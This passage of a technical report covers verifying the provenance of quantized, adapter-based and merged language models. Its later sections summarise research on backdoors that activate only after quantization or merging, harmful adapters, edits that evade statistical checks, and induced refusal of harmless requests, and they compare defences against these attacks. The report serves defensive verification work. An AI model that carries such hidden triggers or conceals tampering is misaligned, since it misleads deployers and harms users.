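    "digest": { "sha256": "91be..." } },
  { "name": "llama.cpp",
    "digest": { "gitCommit": "5e8a..." } }
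]
```

SLSA allows all this but doesn't require any of it, so two quantizers could use different field names or leave out different details. Liu and Tsai want an agreed profile that makes the fields mandatory. They also found that the August 2026 version of Sharif's draft still did not require the importance matrix.

The record should also link the full-precision GGUF file to the provider's signed weights. The quantizer usually makes that file, so a rebuild that starts from it checks only the quantization. Also repeating the 16-bit conversion extends the check back to the signed weights.

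The log keeps a publisher from quietly removing a report that a file didn't match. In principle, one honest rebuilder can expose a false file, because anyone who doubts the report can repeat the work. Several are better in practice, because a dishonest rebuilder could approve a bad file or reject a good one, and users who never rebuild files have to decide whose results to trust. They should look for rebuilders with no connection to the quantizer, and treat a file that nobody has rebuilt as unchecked.

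All this is easiest when every honest rebuild produces the same file. If contraction is on, two honest rebuilders can reach opposite verdicts. They could agree on a short list of permitted environments and accept a file that matches the output of any of them, but somebody then has to keep that list complete. This can be difficult, as none of the three honest results for the older Qwen2.5 model matched the published file.

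Repeating the whole quantization is simpler than rebuilding a random sample of the file, and it catches a change to even a single byte. If an attacker changed *m* of a file's *N* superblocks and a rebuilder checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding a change is at least 1 − *e*^(−*km*/*N*), where *e* is about 2.718. To have a 95% chance of catching an attacker who changed 100 superblocks of a 7-billion-parameter model, the rebuilder would have to check about 810,000, and more if the attacker changed fewer. The digests proving that those superblocks belong to the file would take up to 0.65 gigabytes, and the rebuilder would still need to download the 14-gigabyte source to authenticate the inputs.

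Few rebuilders would need special equipment, because llama.cpp quantizes on an ordinary CPU. Quantizers such as GPTQ and AWQ run on GPUs, and their output may not be reproducible. The harder problem is probably finding someone who considers it worthwhile to store the sources and rebuild every version of every model.

### ggufpacker

theadamdanielsson, who opened the pull request on contraction, has automated part of this work in a tool called ggufpacker. It stores a model's set of quantized files as recipes for deriving them from one source. It then repeats the derivation on several publicly visible build machines and checks that the results agree bit for bit. For files made with contraction off, it publishes signed statements that the derivation succeeded. Because the tool itself fixes the recipe and the other inputs, a publisher who uses it is unlikely to forget one.

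According to Liu and Tsai, ggufpacker exactly reproduces Q8_0 files quantized before the fix, but most k-quants from that period need a correction, a stored set of differences that turns the rebuilt file into the published one. ggufpacker rightly does not issue statements for files that need a correction, because a suitable correction can turn any file into any other, including one with a backdoor.

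The name is easy to confuse with GPUStack's *GGUF Packer*, an unrelated tool that puts models into container images for distribution. Packaging a model this way makes it easier to deploy but is not evidence that anyone has reproduced it.

When an old k-quant has no record of its build environment, quantizing the model again is often more useful than a long search for the original compiler. The publisher, or a deployer with the signed parent, can run a current version of llama.cpp with contraction off, keep the old recipe and importance matrix, and sign the new file with a complete record. The new file's digest will differ from the old file's, so anyone who pinned the old file has to test and approve the replacement.

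## When the rebuilt file differs, and when a match misleads

A deployer may rebuild a published Q4_K_M file from the right parent, recipe and importance matrix, using several compilers and processors, and never get the published digest. The digests can't show whether the publisher altered the file or used another build, but the deployer has both files and can compare the weights.

A match is more conclusive than a mismatch, but only about the quantization. Some attackers prepare a parent model so that it behaves harmfully once it is quantized, and a correct rebuild from that parent reproduces the harmful file exactly.

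### How harmless differences compare with edits

Liu and Tsai measured harmless differences and deliberate edits on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They restored the weights from two files, subtracted one set from the other, and divided each difference by the standard deviation of the weights in its tensor.

Turning off contraction in an Apple build, a harmless change, moved 0.22% of the Q4_K_M weights by a median of 0.014 standard deviations compared with the default build. Simulated tampering changed randomly chosen codes by one step each. This moved the median edited weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly 20 times as far.

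The gap comes from the way the format stores weights. Ignoring the minimum, a restored weight is its scale times its code. A weight with scale 0.0100 and code 9 has the value 0.0900. Another build might choose the scale 0.0101, which gives 0.0909. Raising the code to 10 at the original scale gives 0.1000. Codes are whole numbers, so an attacker who edits one must change the weight by at least one full step. Finer formats have smaller steps, and the median edit was only 0.13 standard deviations in Q5_K and 0.06 in Q6_K.

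The two ranges still overlap, since 1% of the harmless changes in Q4_K_M exceeded 0.26 standard deviations. A single large difference could therefore be harmless, so the deployer has to count how many large differences there are.

### How many edits can hide

Liu and Tsai counted the weights that differed by more than 0.1 standard deviations. They then added more and more random one-step edits to honest rebuilds to find the detection floor, which is the smallest share of edits that the count could reliably detect.

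For a deployer who knows that the two files came from the two Apple builds, the floor was 0.02% of a tensor's weights in Q4_K, 0.005% in Q5_K and IQ4_XS, and 0.05% in Q6_K, where most one-step edits are too small to count.

Deployers usually don't know how the publisher compiled the program, and some honest builds differ much more than others:

| Files compared, in Q4_K | Weights differing by more than 0.1 standard deviations |
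|---|---|
| Two Apple builds | 0.018% |
| Two Apple builds, with an importance matrix | 0.034% |
| An x86 build tuned to its own processor, and a build with contraction off | 0.13% to 0.19% |
| bartowski's published file and a rebuild | 0.13% |

A deployer who has to allow for all of these can object only when the share exceeds 0.19%. With that limit, Liu and Tsai caught every file in which they had edited at least 0.2% of the weights, and raised no false alarms. The model has 1.1 billion weights in Q4_K, so almost 2 million random edits could pass as harmless variation. If the deployer knew the two builds, that number would fall to about 200,000.

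bartowski's file is one of the older ones that Liu and Tsai could not reproduce. They did not use it to set the limit, and its 0.13% falls within the honest range. This is mild evidence that the file is genuine. It makes widespread random editing unlikely but leaves room for a small change.

A count can miss a handful of large edits, so Liu and Tsai also recorded the largest single difference in each model. Honestly built files reached at most 2.36 standard deviations. Moving one code to its farthest possible value produced at least 2.40, and five such edits produced at least 2.57. The gap for a single edit is only 0.04, so an honestly made build that nobody has tested could easily reach 2.40 too.

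All these limits are based on six pairs of files from one model family. A deployer with another model should first quantize its parent with several builds and measure how much the results vary.

### Edits that escape the statistics

Random edits are the easiest kind to detect. Liu and Tsai also changed every scale in the model by the same percentage. The count detected a 2% change, which ruined the model. It did not detect a 0.5% change, but that change raised perplexity by only 0.29%. It also missed up to about 4.7 million edits when they were confined to the weights with the smallest steps. Each of these edits changes its weight very little, so they are a poor way to damage a model.

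Edits aimed at a particular answer are more worrying. In a deliberately limited test, Liu and Tsai made a small set of edits to change the model's next word and succeeded on two of three prompts. For example, the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", while the count and the largest difference both stayed within the honest range.

A result above the limits is therefore a good reason to reject a file, or at least to question the publisher, but a result below them is only a weak reason to accept it. Liu and Tsai don't recommend the statistics as a defence. They rely on exact rebuilding, where any edit changes the digest. If nobody can reproduce the file, quantizing the parent again is safer than interpreting the differences.

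### Error limits in the IETF draft

Sharif's draft for the IETF takes a similar statistical approach, using the largest error and the mean squared error for each layer. It recommends that each implementation set its own maximum and reject files that exceed it, but version 00 suggests no values.

The draft's example gives one layer a largest error of 0.0012 and a mean squared error of 0.00003, which can't both be right. A mean squared error can't exceed the square of the largest error, which here is 0.00000144, and the example's value is about 20 times that limit. A program that reads these records should at least check that the mean squared error is within the limit.

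Even with correct numbers, a small edit barely changes the mean squared error. If ordinary rounding errors are spread evenly between minus half a step and plus half a step, their mean square is 1/12 of a squared step. Moving a weight one full step in a random direction adds one squared step on average, so moving 0.2% of the weights raises the layer's mean squared error by 12 × 0.2%, or 2.4%. A limit loose enough to accept different models and importance matrices would also accept this increase. The largest error may not change at all, because it usually occurs in the block with the coarsest steps.

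Liu and Tsai note that targeted edits like theirs evade this kind of check. A dishonest quantizer can also do harm without producing unusual errors. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* that choosing which way to round certain weights is enough to plant a backdoor, with no loss of accuracy.

The error figures can reveal a broken conversion or a file made from a very different parent. But a deployer shouldn't simply trust the quantizer's figures, and recomputing them requires both the parent and the quantized file. Someone who also has the recipe and importance matrix could attempt a full rebuild, which is a much stronger test.

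### Why a random sample is not enough

Rebuilding a random sample of superblocks seems to take less compute than rebuilding the whole file. The chance of detecting tampering depends on how many superblocks the attacker changed.

If *m* of a file's *N* superblocks are false, one random check misses them with probability 1 − *m*/*N*, and *k* checks all miss with probability at most (1 − *m*/*N*)^*k*. This is never more than *e*^(−*km*/*N*), so the chance of detection is at least 1 − *e*^(−*km*/*N*). For 95% detection, *km*/*N* has to be about 3. The table applies this to the 27 million superblocks of a 7-billion-parameter model.

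| Superblocks changed | Checks for 95% detection | Share of the file |
|---|---|---|
| 270,000 | 300 | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 8,100 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 810,000 | 3% |
| 1 | 25.7 million | 95% |

(The last row uses the exact probability, *k*/*N*, because the approximation asks for more checks than there are superblocks.)

Checking a sample of superblocks therefore quickly exposes a file made from the wrong parent, because nearly every superblock will differ, but it can easily miss a targeted edit, which may change very few. Sampling also works only if legitimate builds produce identical superblocks. With contraction on, some superblocks in legitimate builds differ too, and the deployer must again judge whether a difference is harmless.

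Since the deployer has to download the whole parent in either case, sampling saves little, and a full rebuild is the better choice.

### Parents that misbehave only after quantization

Even if the quantizer is honest, an attacker can cause harm through the parent. Quantization rounds many slightly different weights to the same value, so many different parents produce the same quantized file, and those parents needn't behave alike. An attacker can look for a parent that behaves well but rounds to a file that doesn't.

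*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that this works for k-quants. The same researchers' 2024 attack targeted simpler formats, in which a fixed rule determines how each weight rounds. It did not carry over to k-quants because their scales are chosen by a search. The 2025 attack gets around that search, and one prepared parent can affect nine k-quant formats at once.

The attacker in this study publishes a full-precision model and does nothing more. Someone else, acting in good faith, quantizes it and uploads the result. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which Egashira and colleagues prepared for all nine formats.

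| Test | Original, full precision | Prepared, full precision | Prepared, Q4_K_M | Prepared, worst format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code with no detected vulnerability | 71.5% | 100.0% | 36.1% | 11.3% (Q3_K_S) |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.9% | 77.1% | 85.9% (Q5_K_S) |
| Harmless requests refused with an excuse | 0.7% | 1.6% | 23.4% | 31.7% (Q3_K_L) |

The paper's headline figures compare the prepared model at full precision with its worst format, which was different for each behavior. Insecure code rose by 88.7 percentage points, unwanted mentions by 85.0 and refusals by 30.1. The effect in the popular Q4_K_M format was smaller but still severe. Sharif's draft overstates the result by citing 88.7% as a success rate for attacks on quantized models in general, when the figure comes from one scenario on one model.

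The model had been prepared to write insecure code once quantized, but at full precision it wrote safer code than the original, so a careful deployer might have preferred it. Ordinary benchmarks wouldn't have exposed the problem after quantization either. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the prepared model's Q4_K_M version scored 64.8%, against 65.9% for the original at full precision.

In a separate experiment on four small models, Egashira and colleagues targeted the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The prepared models complied with 0 to 15% of such requests at full precision and with 75 to 94% when quantized to Q4_K_M.

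The attack failed when Liu and Tsai ran the published code on a 0.5-billion-parameter model in a preliminary test, but other groups have reproduced and extended it. In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) applied the 2024 attack to four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The models complied with no harmful requests at full precision, but with 82 to 89% of them after quantization.

Choosing a different quantizer offers little protection. *Widening the Gap* (Zhan and colleagues, 2026) extended the threat to AWQ, GPTQ and GGUF's IQ formats, where earlier attacks had failed. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) points out that an outsider has to guess which format people will use, but an insider at a vendor may know it in advance.

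The problem can come from an adapter rather than the parent model. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an adapter that turns harmful when the user quantizes the base model it runs on. The attacker doesn't change the base model and doesn't need to know how the user will quantize it.

### Why signatures and rebuilds pass

Suppose a fine-tuner publishes and signs a prepared 16-bit model. A volunteer verifies the signature, quantizes the model with contraction off and signs a complete lineage statement. Three independent rebuilders repeat the quantization and get the same digest.

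These records are all true: the fine-tuner released that parent, the volunteer quantized it as stated, and the rebuilders got the same file. The volunteer still signed a harmful file, despite doing nothing wrong. Liu and Tsai state that no check of the quantization step can detect this attack, because the quantization is done honestly.

Error limits don't solve this either, because the program has rounded every weight by its normal rules. Sharif's draft still lists the attack among the threats it addresses. Seo and colleagues found that quantization disturbed the prepared models more than clean versions of them, but a deployer rarely has a clean version for comparison.

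An importance matrix raises a similar problem, because a dishonest quantizer could choose a harmful one and record its digest correctly, and every rebuild would still match. A deployer can check for this, at least partly, by computing a new matrix from the stated sample text. Matrices computed honestly from the same text differ very slightly, so a large difference would need an explanation.

The signature chain still helps a deployer judge the risk, because it identifies who released the parent. To prepare a signed Granite model, an attacker would have to work inside IBM or reach the weights before IBM signed them, whereas an unknown fine-tuner could prepare a model without doing either. If somebody later discovers a prepared parent, the deployer can use its digest to find every quantized copy whose lineage statement names it. Models fine-tuned from that parent need checking too, because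 the attack in Dong and colleagues' *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) survives further adaptation, according to Seo and colleagues.

### Defences and what they cost

Most defences try to disturb the relation between the parent's weights and the values they round to. The simplest adds a little random noise to the weights before quantizing. Egashira and colleagues found that noise works on k-quants, but the right amount depends on the model. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 restored the original security. For Llama 3.1 8B, 0.0001 was enough, and 0.001 began to reduce quality. They found these values by testing several on models they had attacked themselves. Somebody who doesn't know whether a model is compromised can't tune the noise that way.

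Other defences choose how to round each weight. *Nearest is Not Dearest* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) presents EFRAP, a method designed for image classifiers that deliberately rounds some weights away from their nearest value. *Breaking the Rounding Trap* (Zheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to language models. Its method, QuantGuard, uses a small set of ordinary text to learn which rounding decisions to reverse while keeping the model's output close to the original. In tests on six models, in one 8-bit and two 4-bit formats, QuantGuard reduced the attacks' success to about the level of a clean model and largely preserved general ability.

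In *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose QVec, which subtracts the shift that quantization causes in the weights. Seo and colleagues' method, ReQOR, runs harmless prompts to find the main ways quantization changed each layer's output, then adds a correction to the quantized model that reverses those changes.

Seo and colleagues compared these defences across 36 combinations of four models, three older attacks and three kinds of bad behaviour. They also tested the defences against Zhan and colleagues' newer attack.

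| Defence | Highest attack success in the 36 combinations | Success of the newer attack | Change in MMLU score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 68% | 0 |
| Noise of 0.001 | 11% | 59% | −2.7 to +0.7 |
| QVec | 6% | 66% | −11.4 to −4.9 |
| QuantGuard | 63% | 69% | −0.3 to +1.4 |
| ReQOR, small | 12% | 7% | +0.5 to +2.3 |
| ReQOR, full | 11% | 0.3% | +0.9 to +3.2 |

The MMLU changes are relative to the undefended quantized models and cover only the older attacks. QuantGuard's 63% comes from a single combination, and it kept the attacks below 4% in the other 35. Its failure against the newer attack is more serious. Seo and colleagues suggest that this attack distorts the set of values available for rounding, so choosing differently among them may not be enough.

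ReQOR did best overall in its developers' own tests. They did not test it against an attacker who anticipates the defence, and they name this as a gap. The main tests of both QuantGuard and ReQOR used 8-bit and simple 4-bit formats, so they don't show how well either method would work on a Q4_K_M file.

### Recording a defended file

Liu and Tsai point out that QuantGuard and EFRAP, defences that change the rounding, produce a different file from the one that standard quantization would. A deployer who rebuilds the file from the signed parent with standard quantization will therefore get a mismatch, even though the publisher was trying to make the model safer.

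A publisher can handle this by recording two transformations. QuantGuard adjusts the model before quantization and leaves the quantizer unchanged, so the publisher could save the adjusted full-precision model, sign it as a derivative of the original, and quantize it in the usual way. Others can then repeat the quantization exactly. The adjustment is harder to reproduce because it involves training, and the lineage statement for it would need the program, the settings and the digest of the sample text. For added noise, the random seed and the program that generated it may be enough.

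ReQOR fits more easily into a signature chain. It leaves the quantized file unchanged and stores the correction in a separate adapter, so the quantized file still matches its rebuild. The adapter needs its own signature and a lineage statement that names both the full-precision parent and the quantized model. The small version increased the models' memory requirements by about 3%, while the full version raised them from 2.8 to 4.9 gigabytes on average.

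Deployers should not accept an unrecorded defence as an explanation for a mismatch, because a dishonest quantizer could give the same explanation for a file with a backdoor.

### Testing the quantized file itself

Whatever defence the publisher used, a deployer should test the exact file that users will run, because a safety test of the parent or of another format doesn't carry over to it. Egashira and colleagues' prepared Llama model mentioned McDonald's in 24% of its answers when quantized to Q3_K_S and in 86% when quantized to Q5_K_S.

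The tests have to cover bad behaviour as well as lost ability. A deployer can give the parent and the quantized file the same few hundred prompts and compare how often each refuses harmless requests, complies with harmful ones and writes code with security flaws. Differences as large as those in *Mind the Gap* would be obvious. Of 200 harmless requests, that paper's prepared model would refuse about 3 at full precision and 47 in Q4_K_M.

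A careful attacker could choose an attack that is harder to notice. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* discusses attacks on specialised subjects, such as military terminology, whose effects look like the ordinary limitations of a small model. General prompts would probably miss these, so the deployer needs to test the model with questions from the field where people will use it.

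A signed test result should include the digest of the tested file. A result that names only the parent is not evidence about the quantized file, even if every signature linking the two is valid.

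## Merging models and adapters

Someone who fine-tunes an IBM Granite model with an adapter can publish the adapter separately or merge it into the model. If it stays separate, IBM's signature still covers the base model, and only the adapter needs a new signature and a statement naming its base. Merging creates new weights that neither IBM's signature nor the adapter's covers, so somebody has to sign the merged model as a new derivative and record how it was made.

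Keeping the adapter separate from the base model is better for anyone who wants users to be able to check the result. The base model's bytes don't change, so nobody has to repeat a merge to check them.

### How an adapter changes a model

The most common kind of adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), stores two small matrices, *A* and *B*, for each matrix *W* that it modifies. Merging replaces *W* with

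*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

The rank *r* is the number of rows in *A* and columns in *B*, and *α* is a constant the fine-tuner chooses. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, *A* and *B* together have 131,072, or 0.8% as many. If *α* is 32, the program doubles *BA* before adding it.

With a separate adapter, the program applies *W* and (*α*/*r*)*BA* to each input and adds the results, so *W* never changes.

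### Signing a separate adapter

An adapter normally comes as a folder with a weight file and a configuration file. The fine-tuner can sign this folder with the OMS tools like any other model. The signature also covers *α*, *r* and the list of matrices to modify, because these are in the configuration file. The adapter's folder should not be inside the base model's folder, because the extra files would make IBM's signature fail verification.

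The configuration identifies the base model less precisely. In an example from Hugging Face's documentation of PEFT, its library for adapters, the base is "bert-base-uncased" and the revision is null. According to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, the loader reads the base model's name from the configuration. Without a revision, the user gets whatever version the repository holds at the time of loading. The adapter's signature verifies whichever base model is used, and the adapter will load on any model whose matrices have the right names and shapes, including a tampered copy.

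The lineage statement should therefore contain the base model's root digest, and the deployer should check IBM's signature on the copy that the program loads. Several other details also affect how the combination behaves:

- **The scale.** Many programs let the user change an adapter's strength when loading it, which overrides the signed value.
- **Other adapters.** Two adapters loaded together both change the output. Their order affects only the rounding if each was made for the plain base model, but an adapter trained on top of another one needs that one as well.
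- **The base model's number format.** An adapter can behave differently on a quantized base, and the attack in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* depends on this.
- **The tokenizer and chat template**, if the fine-tuner changed either.

In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) argue that a deployer needs to verify both the base and the adapter and preserve a cryptographic link between them. They write that current systems can't attest to a combination of models, adapters and prompt templates assembled at run time.

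A deployer can partly make up for this by signing a short file that lists the digests of the base model and each adapter, the scales, the order and the number format. The file's digest then identifies the combination, and test results can refer to it. The signature only shows what the deployer meant to load, so the program that runs the model has to read the file and reject any other combination.

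### C2PA's two ways to describe an adapter

C2PA allows two descriptions of a model that runs with an adapter. In one, the publisher treats the adapter as a fine-tuned model. The credential for an output, such as an image, then names the adapter as the model that produced it, and the adapter's credential lists the base model as an ingredient. Readers of these credentials have to know that an adapter can't run on its own.

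The publisher can instead describe the base and the adapter as an ensemble of two models that produced the output together. The base then appears twice, as a member of the ensemble and as an ingredient of the adapter. C2PA counts this duplication as a drawback, but it lets a deployer compare the digests of the two entries. If they differ, the adapter ran on a different base from the one it was made for.

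Describing the model as an ensemble is better for a deployer, especially with several adapters, but C2PA has no guidance yet on how to write that description, so two publishers may write it differently. Its guidance on adapters also doesn't mention the scale or the loading order.

### Rounding when merging an adapter

The formula for *W*′ gives an exact result, but the program has to round that result to store it. In bfloat16, the next value above 1.0 is 1.0078. Suppose a weight in the base model is 1.0 and two adapters each add 0.003 to it.

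| Procedure | Calculation | Stored weight |
|---|---|---|
| Merge one adapter, save in bfloat16, merge the other | 1.003 becomes 1.0, and again 1.003 becomes 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Add both changes, then save in bfloat16 | 1.006 becomes 1.0078 | 1.0078 |

Merging two adapters one at a time loses both changes, while adding the changes together first makes the total slightly too large. Both procedures are legitimate, but they produce files with different digests.

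The order in which adapters are merged can also change the result. Suppose a weight starts at 1.0, one adapter adds 0.003, the other subtracts 0.003, and the program saves the weight in bfloat16 after each merge. Bfloat16 values just below 1.0 are 0.0039 apart, half the spacing just above it. If the program adds first, 1.003 rounds to 1.0, and then 0.997 rounds to 0.9961. If it subtracts first, 0.997 rounds to 0.9961, and then 0.9991 rounds to 1.0.

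Most weights are much smaller than 1, but the gap between adjacent bfloat16 values shrinks as the values get smaller. Rounding leaves a bfloat16 weight unchanged if the change is less than about 0.2% of the weight's size. Fine-tuning often makes small changes that rounding can erase, so the lineage statement has to record the order of the merge operations, the number format used for the arithmetic, and every point at which the program saved or rounded the weights.

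Rounding also makes the merged model slightly different from the base model and adapter used separately. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Model merging leads to different output*, a user merged a 32-bit adapter into a bfloat16 model. Only about 10% of the values in the model's last layer stayed identical, and some changed significantly. A reply called some loss of precision inevitable. The thread covers only one user's model, so it doesn't show how large the effect usually is, but it is a good reason to test the merged file even if somebody has already tested the adapter.

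### Combining adapters before merging them

A fine-tuner can also combine several adapters into one. AdapterHub's *merging adapters* explains that there are several ways to do this because an adapter's two matrices, *A* and *B*, depend on each other. The fine-tuner can average the products *BA*, or average *A* and *B* separately and then multiply the averages.

Averaging the adapters' products gives a different result from averaging their *B* and *A* matrices separately. In the simplest case, each matrix is a single number. One adapter has *B* = 1 and *A* = 2, so its product is 2. The other has *B* = 3 and *A* = 1, so its product is 3. The average of the products is 2.5, but averaging the matrices gives *B* = 2 and *A* = 1.5, whose product is 3.

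PEFT offers both approaches. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods*, the methods with "svd" in their names work on the products, and their counterparts without it work on the separate matrices. A lineage statement therefore needs the method's full name, because "merged with magnitude pruning" could mean either version.

### Four ways to merge whole models

People also merge complete models, usually several fine-tuned versions of one base. Weighted averaging multiplies each parent's weights by that parent's share and adds the results. The other common methods start from the difference between each parent's weights and the base model's.

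**Task arithmetic** multiplies each parent's changes from the base model by a chosen number and adds the results to the base. With two parents, each merged weight is *w*′ = *w*₀ + *λ*₁(*w*₁ − *w*₀) + *λ*₂(*w*₂ − *w*₀), and each further parent adds another term.

**TIES** is designed to keep the parents' changes from cancelling each other out. According to Hugging Face's *Model merging*, it trims each parent's less important changes, chooses a sign for each weight, and averages only the changes with that sign.

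**DARE** drops a random selection of each parent's changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it drops half, it doubles the others. The program then combines the remaining changes by task arithmetic or TIES.

Suppose three parents change one weight by +0.05, −0.02 and −0.01. The table shows how the merged weight differs from the base, with no trimming in TIES, a drop rate of one half in DARE, and every *λ* equal to 1.

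| Method | Change from the base | Settings needed to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted averaging, equal shares | +0.0067 | Each parent's share |
| Task arithmetic | +0.02 | Base model, each *λ* |
| TIES, sign chosen by total size | +0.05 | Base model, weights, share of changes kept, sign rule |
| TIES, sign chosen by number of parents | −0.015 | The same |
| DARE, dropping the −0.01 | +0.06 | Base model, weights, drop rate, random seed, method for combining the rest |
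| DARE, dropping the +0.05 | −0.06 | The same |

The sign rule alone changes the TIES result from an increase to a decrease, and so does the random selection in DARE. Someone who knows only that a model is "a TIES merge" of three parents can't rebuild it.

Task arithmetic, TIES and DARE also take the base model as an input, even if the publisher thinks of it only as a reference point. Rearranging the task arithmetic formula gives the base a coefficient of 1 minus the sum of the *λ* values, which is −2 for three parents with *λ* = 1. Using the wrong revision of the base would therefore change the merged model considerably, so the lineage statement has to include the base model's digest too.

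### What a mergekit recipe leaves open

Arcee AI's *mergekit* is a widely used program for merging language models. The user writes a recipe that names the method, the parents, the base model, the weights and the number format, and can also set the tokenizer and chat template. The program writes a model card with some details of the merge. A good lineage statement can include the whole recipe, but the recipe may lack several things needed to rebuild the model.

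**Digests.** The recipe identifies models by repository name or folder, so the publisher has to add the digest of each one.

A 2024 copy of mergekit's settings leaves the random seed unset by default (Goddard, 2024, *phi-2-merge / mergekit /options.py*), so a publisher who runs DARE without choosing a seed may be unable to repeat their own merge. PEFT users have a similar problem. The pruning function in Hugging Face's *Model merge* has settings for how much to keep and whether to choose at random, but none for a seed. To make the merge repeatable, the user has to set PyTorch's seed beforehand, and a rebuild has to draw the random numbers in the same order.

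The user sometimesanotion, who publishes merged models, found that the recipes for two earlier releases no longer worked in newer versions of mergekit. A bug in one method saved some tensors in the wrong shape.

mergekit can do its arithmetic on a CPU or a GPU. It splits the output into several files. In Goddard's copy, each file holds up to 5 billion weights by default. Changing this limit produces different files with the same weights, which a rebuilder can confirm by comparing tensors.

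When a mergekit configuration includes tokenizer settings, the merged tokenizer combines the vocabularies of all the parents by default. If a parent lacks a token, mergekit fills in the missing embedding from the base model, from the only parent that has it, or with an average. The "auto" setting for the chat template picks the most common one among the parents. Users may not expect this, so it is safer to specify the template.

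Mismatched tokenizers can also cause a merge to go wrong without raising an error. Hugging Face warns that fully fine-tuned models may each have added a different special token at the same position in the vocabulary. A merge would then blend the weights of unrelated tokens, and a rebuild would reproduce the mistake exactly.

### Whether two machines produce the same merge

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether mergekit produces identical bytes on different machines. *MergeSE* (2026), which presents a merging tool for software engineering models, states that all its merges are deterministic given the same seed, and *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) states that its merges on a CPU are exactly reproducible. But repeating a merge on one computer can't show that another type of processor would produce the same output. llama.cpp's quantizer, for example, gave consistent results on each of two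 machines, but the results differed between the machines.

In *Conflict-Free Replicated Data Types for Neural Network Model Merging*, Gillespie (2026) examined 26 merge methods, including averaging, TIES and DARE, to find out whether people working separately could arrive at the same model. Five methods gave different results when the user swapped the order of two parents. In tests on small matrices, the results of 25 methods depended on how the user grouped the parents.

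Averaging the same parents in different groupings can produce different weights. If three parents have weights of 1, 2 and 6, their average is 3. Averaging 1 and 2 first and then averaging the result with 6 gives 3.75, while starting with 2 and 6 gives 2.5. A publisher who merges in stages should therefore write a lineage statement for each stage or record the complete sequence.

Gillespie's program sorts the parents by their SHA-256 digests and derives the random seed from the same digests. In one test, 100 simulated participants received the parents in 20 different random orders and always produced identical bytes. The experiments used only one type of GPU, and his proof assumes the same processor instructions and library versions on every machine. He says that comparing results across different hardware is a necessary next step.

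Publishers could adopt this rule for lineage without the rest of his system. It removes two settings that people forget to record. It also gives a dishonest publisher less freedom to try many seeds and keep a harmful result, although the other settings still leave some freedom to do this.

Sorting the parents is useful even when a method shouldn't depend on their order. The method in Xia (2026), *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging*, treats all parents alike, so its formula gives the same result in any order. However, a program that adds the parents' contributions in a different order can still round some weights differently, as it can with two adapters. Xia also tested a version that processed the parents one after another, using a formula that does depend on the order. That version lost 18.4 percentage points of accuracy.

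Two machines that compute the same plain average of model weights may produce different files. Suppose both compute in 32 bits, one with fused multiply-add and one without, and then round to bfloat16. A difference in the last bit of the 32-bit result survives the rounding only if the two results fall on either side of the midpoint between two bfloat16 values, which happens about once in 65,536 cases. If every weight of an 8-billion-parameter model had such a difference, about 120,000 weights would still differ in the finished file, and the digests would almost certainly not match.

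The rebuilder could still learn more from this mismatch than from a mismatch in a k-quant. Averaging involves no search, so each merged weight depends only on the corresponding weights of the parents. Apart from results very close to zero, no weight should differ by more than one bfloat16 step, and a larger difference needs an explanation. TIES is less predictable, because a tiny difference near the trimming limit can determine whether a change is kept.

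Until somebody tests this properly, a publisher should merge on a CPU, repeat the merge on a second type of processor, and record both results. If the results differ, the lineage statement should identify the build environment that produced the published file.

### Parents without signatures

A merged model often has several parents, and some may be unsigned. The publisher should list all of them with their digests and say which ones had a valid signature. The statement for a merge of two fine-tuned Granite models could include this fragment, with invented names and values:

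```json
"resolvedDependencies": [
  { "name": "base model: ibm-granite/granite-8b",
    "digest": { "sha256": "a94b..." },
    "annotations": { "signer": "IBM" } },
  { "name": "parent: acme-Granite-legal",
    "digest": { "sha256": "e07d..." },
    "annotations": { "signer": "Acme" } },
  { "name": "parent: volunteer-Granite-poetry",
    "digest": { "sha256": "58c3..." },
    "annotations": { "signer": "none found",
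                     "revision": "9d41..." } }
]
```

SLSA treats this list as unordered, so the merge order belongs with the method and weights under `externalParameters`.

For the unsigned poetry model, the digest shows which bytes the publisher claims to have used. A deployer can download the stated revision and compare its digest. A match confirms that the hub now has the same file, but the account name is the only evidence of who made it. The person doing the merge can't fix this by signing the poetry model, because they don't know how its author made it. They can ask the author to sign it, or leave it out of the merge.

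A deployer who requires a signed origin for all the weights should reject a merge with even one unsigned parent. IBM's signature on the base model and Acme's on the legal model provide no evidence about the unsigned poetry model, and every method described here can carry the poetry model's changes into the result. Giving the poetry model a small share in the merge limits those changes only if they weren't large to begin with. The deployer can measure them by subtracting the base model's weights from the poetry model's.

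A less strict deployer can examine the unsigned parent, sign it for internal use and repeat the merge. As with quantized copies, if a parent turns out to be harmful, a deployer can use its digest to find every merge that lists it as a parent. Spoczynski and Melara count merges among the relationships that current signing systems can't verify efficiently, so for now a deployer may have to search the statements with their own program.

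### When acceptable parents make a harmful model

Checks on the individual parents may miss harmful behavior that appears only after merging. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered pairs of models so that each largely kept its refusals, but the merged models gave harmful answers to 72 to 85% of harmful requests. Merges of the unaltered models gave harmful answers to 2 to 24%, about the same as their parents, so merging alone did not cause the increase.

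Testing each parent separately would have raised suspicion in some cases. One Llama 2 parent gave harmful answers to 3% of the requests before it was altered and 26% afterward. The altered Mistral models would have been harder to notice because the originals already gave harmful answers to more than a fifth of the requests. A deployer who has only the altered parent may not know what rate to expect.

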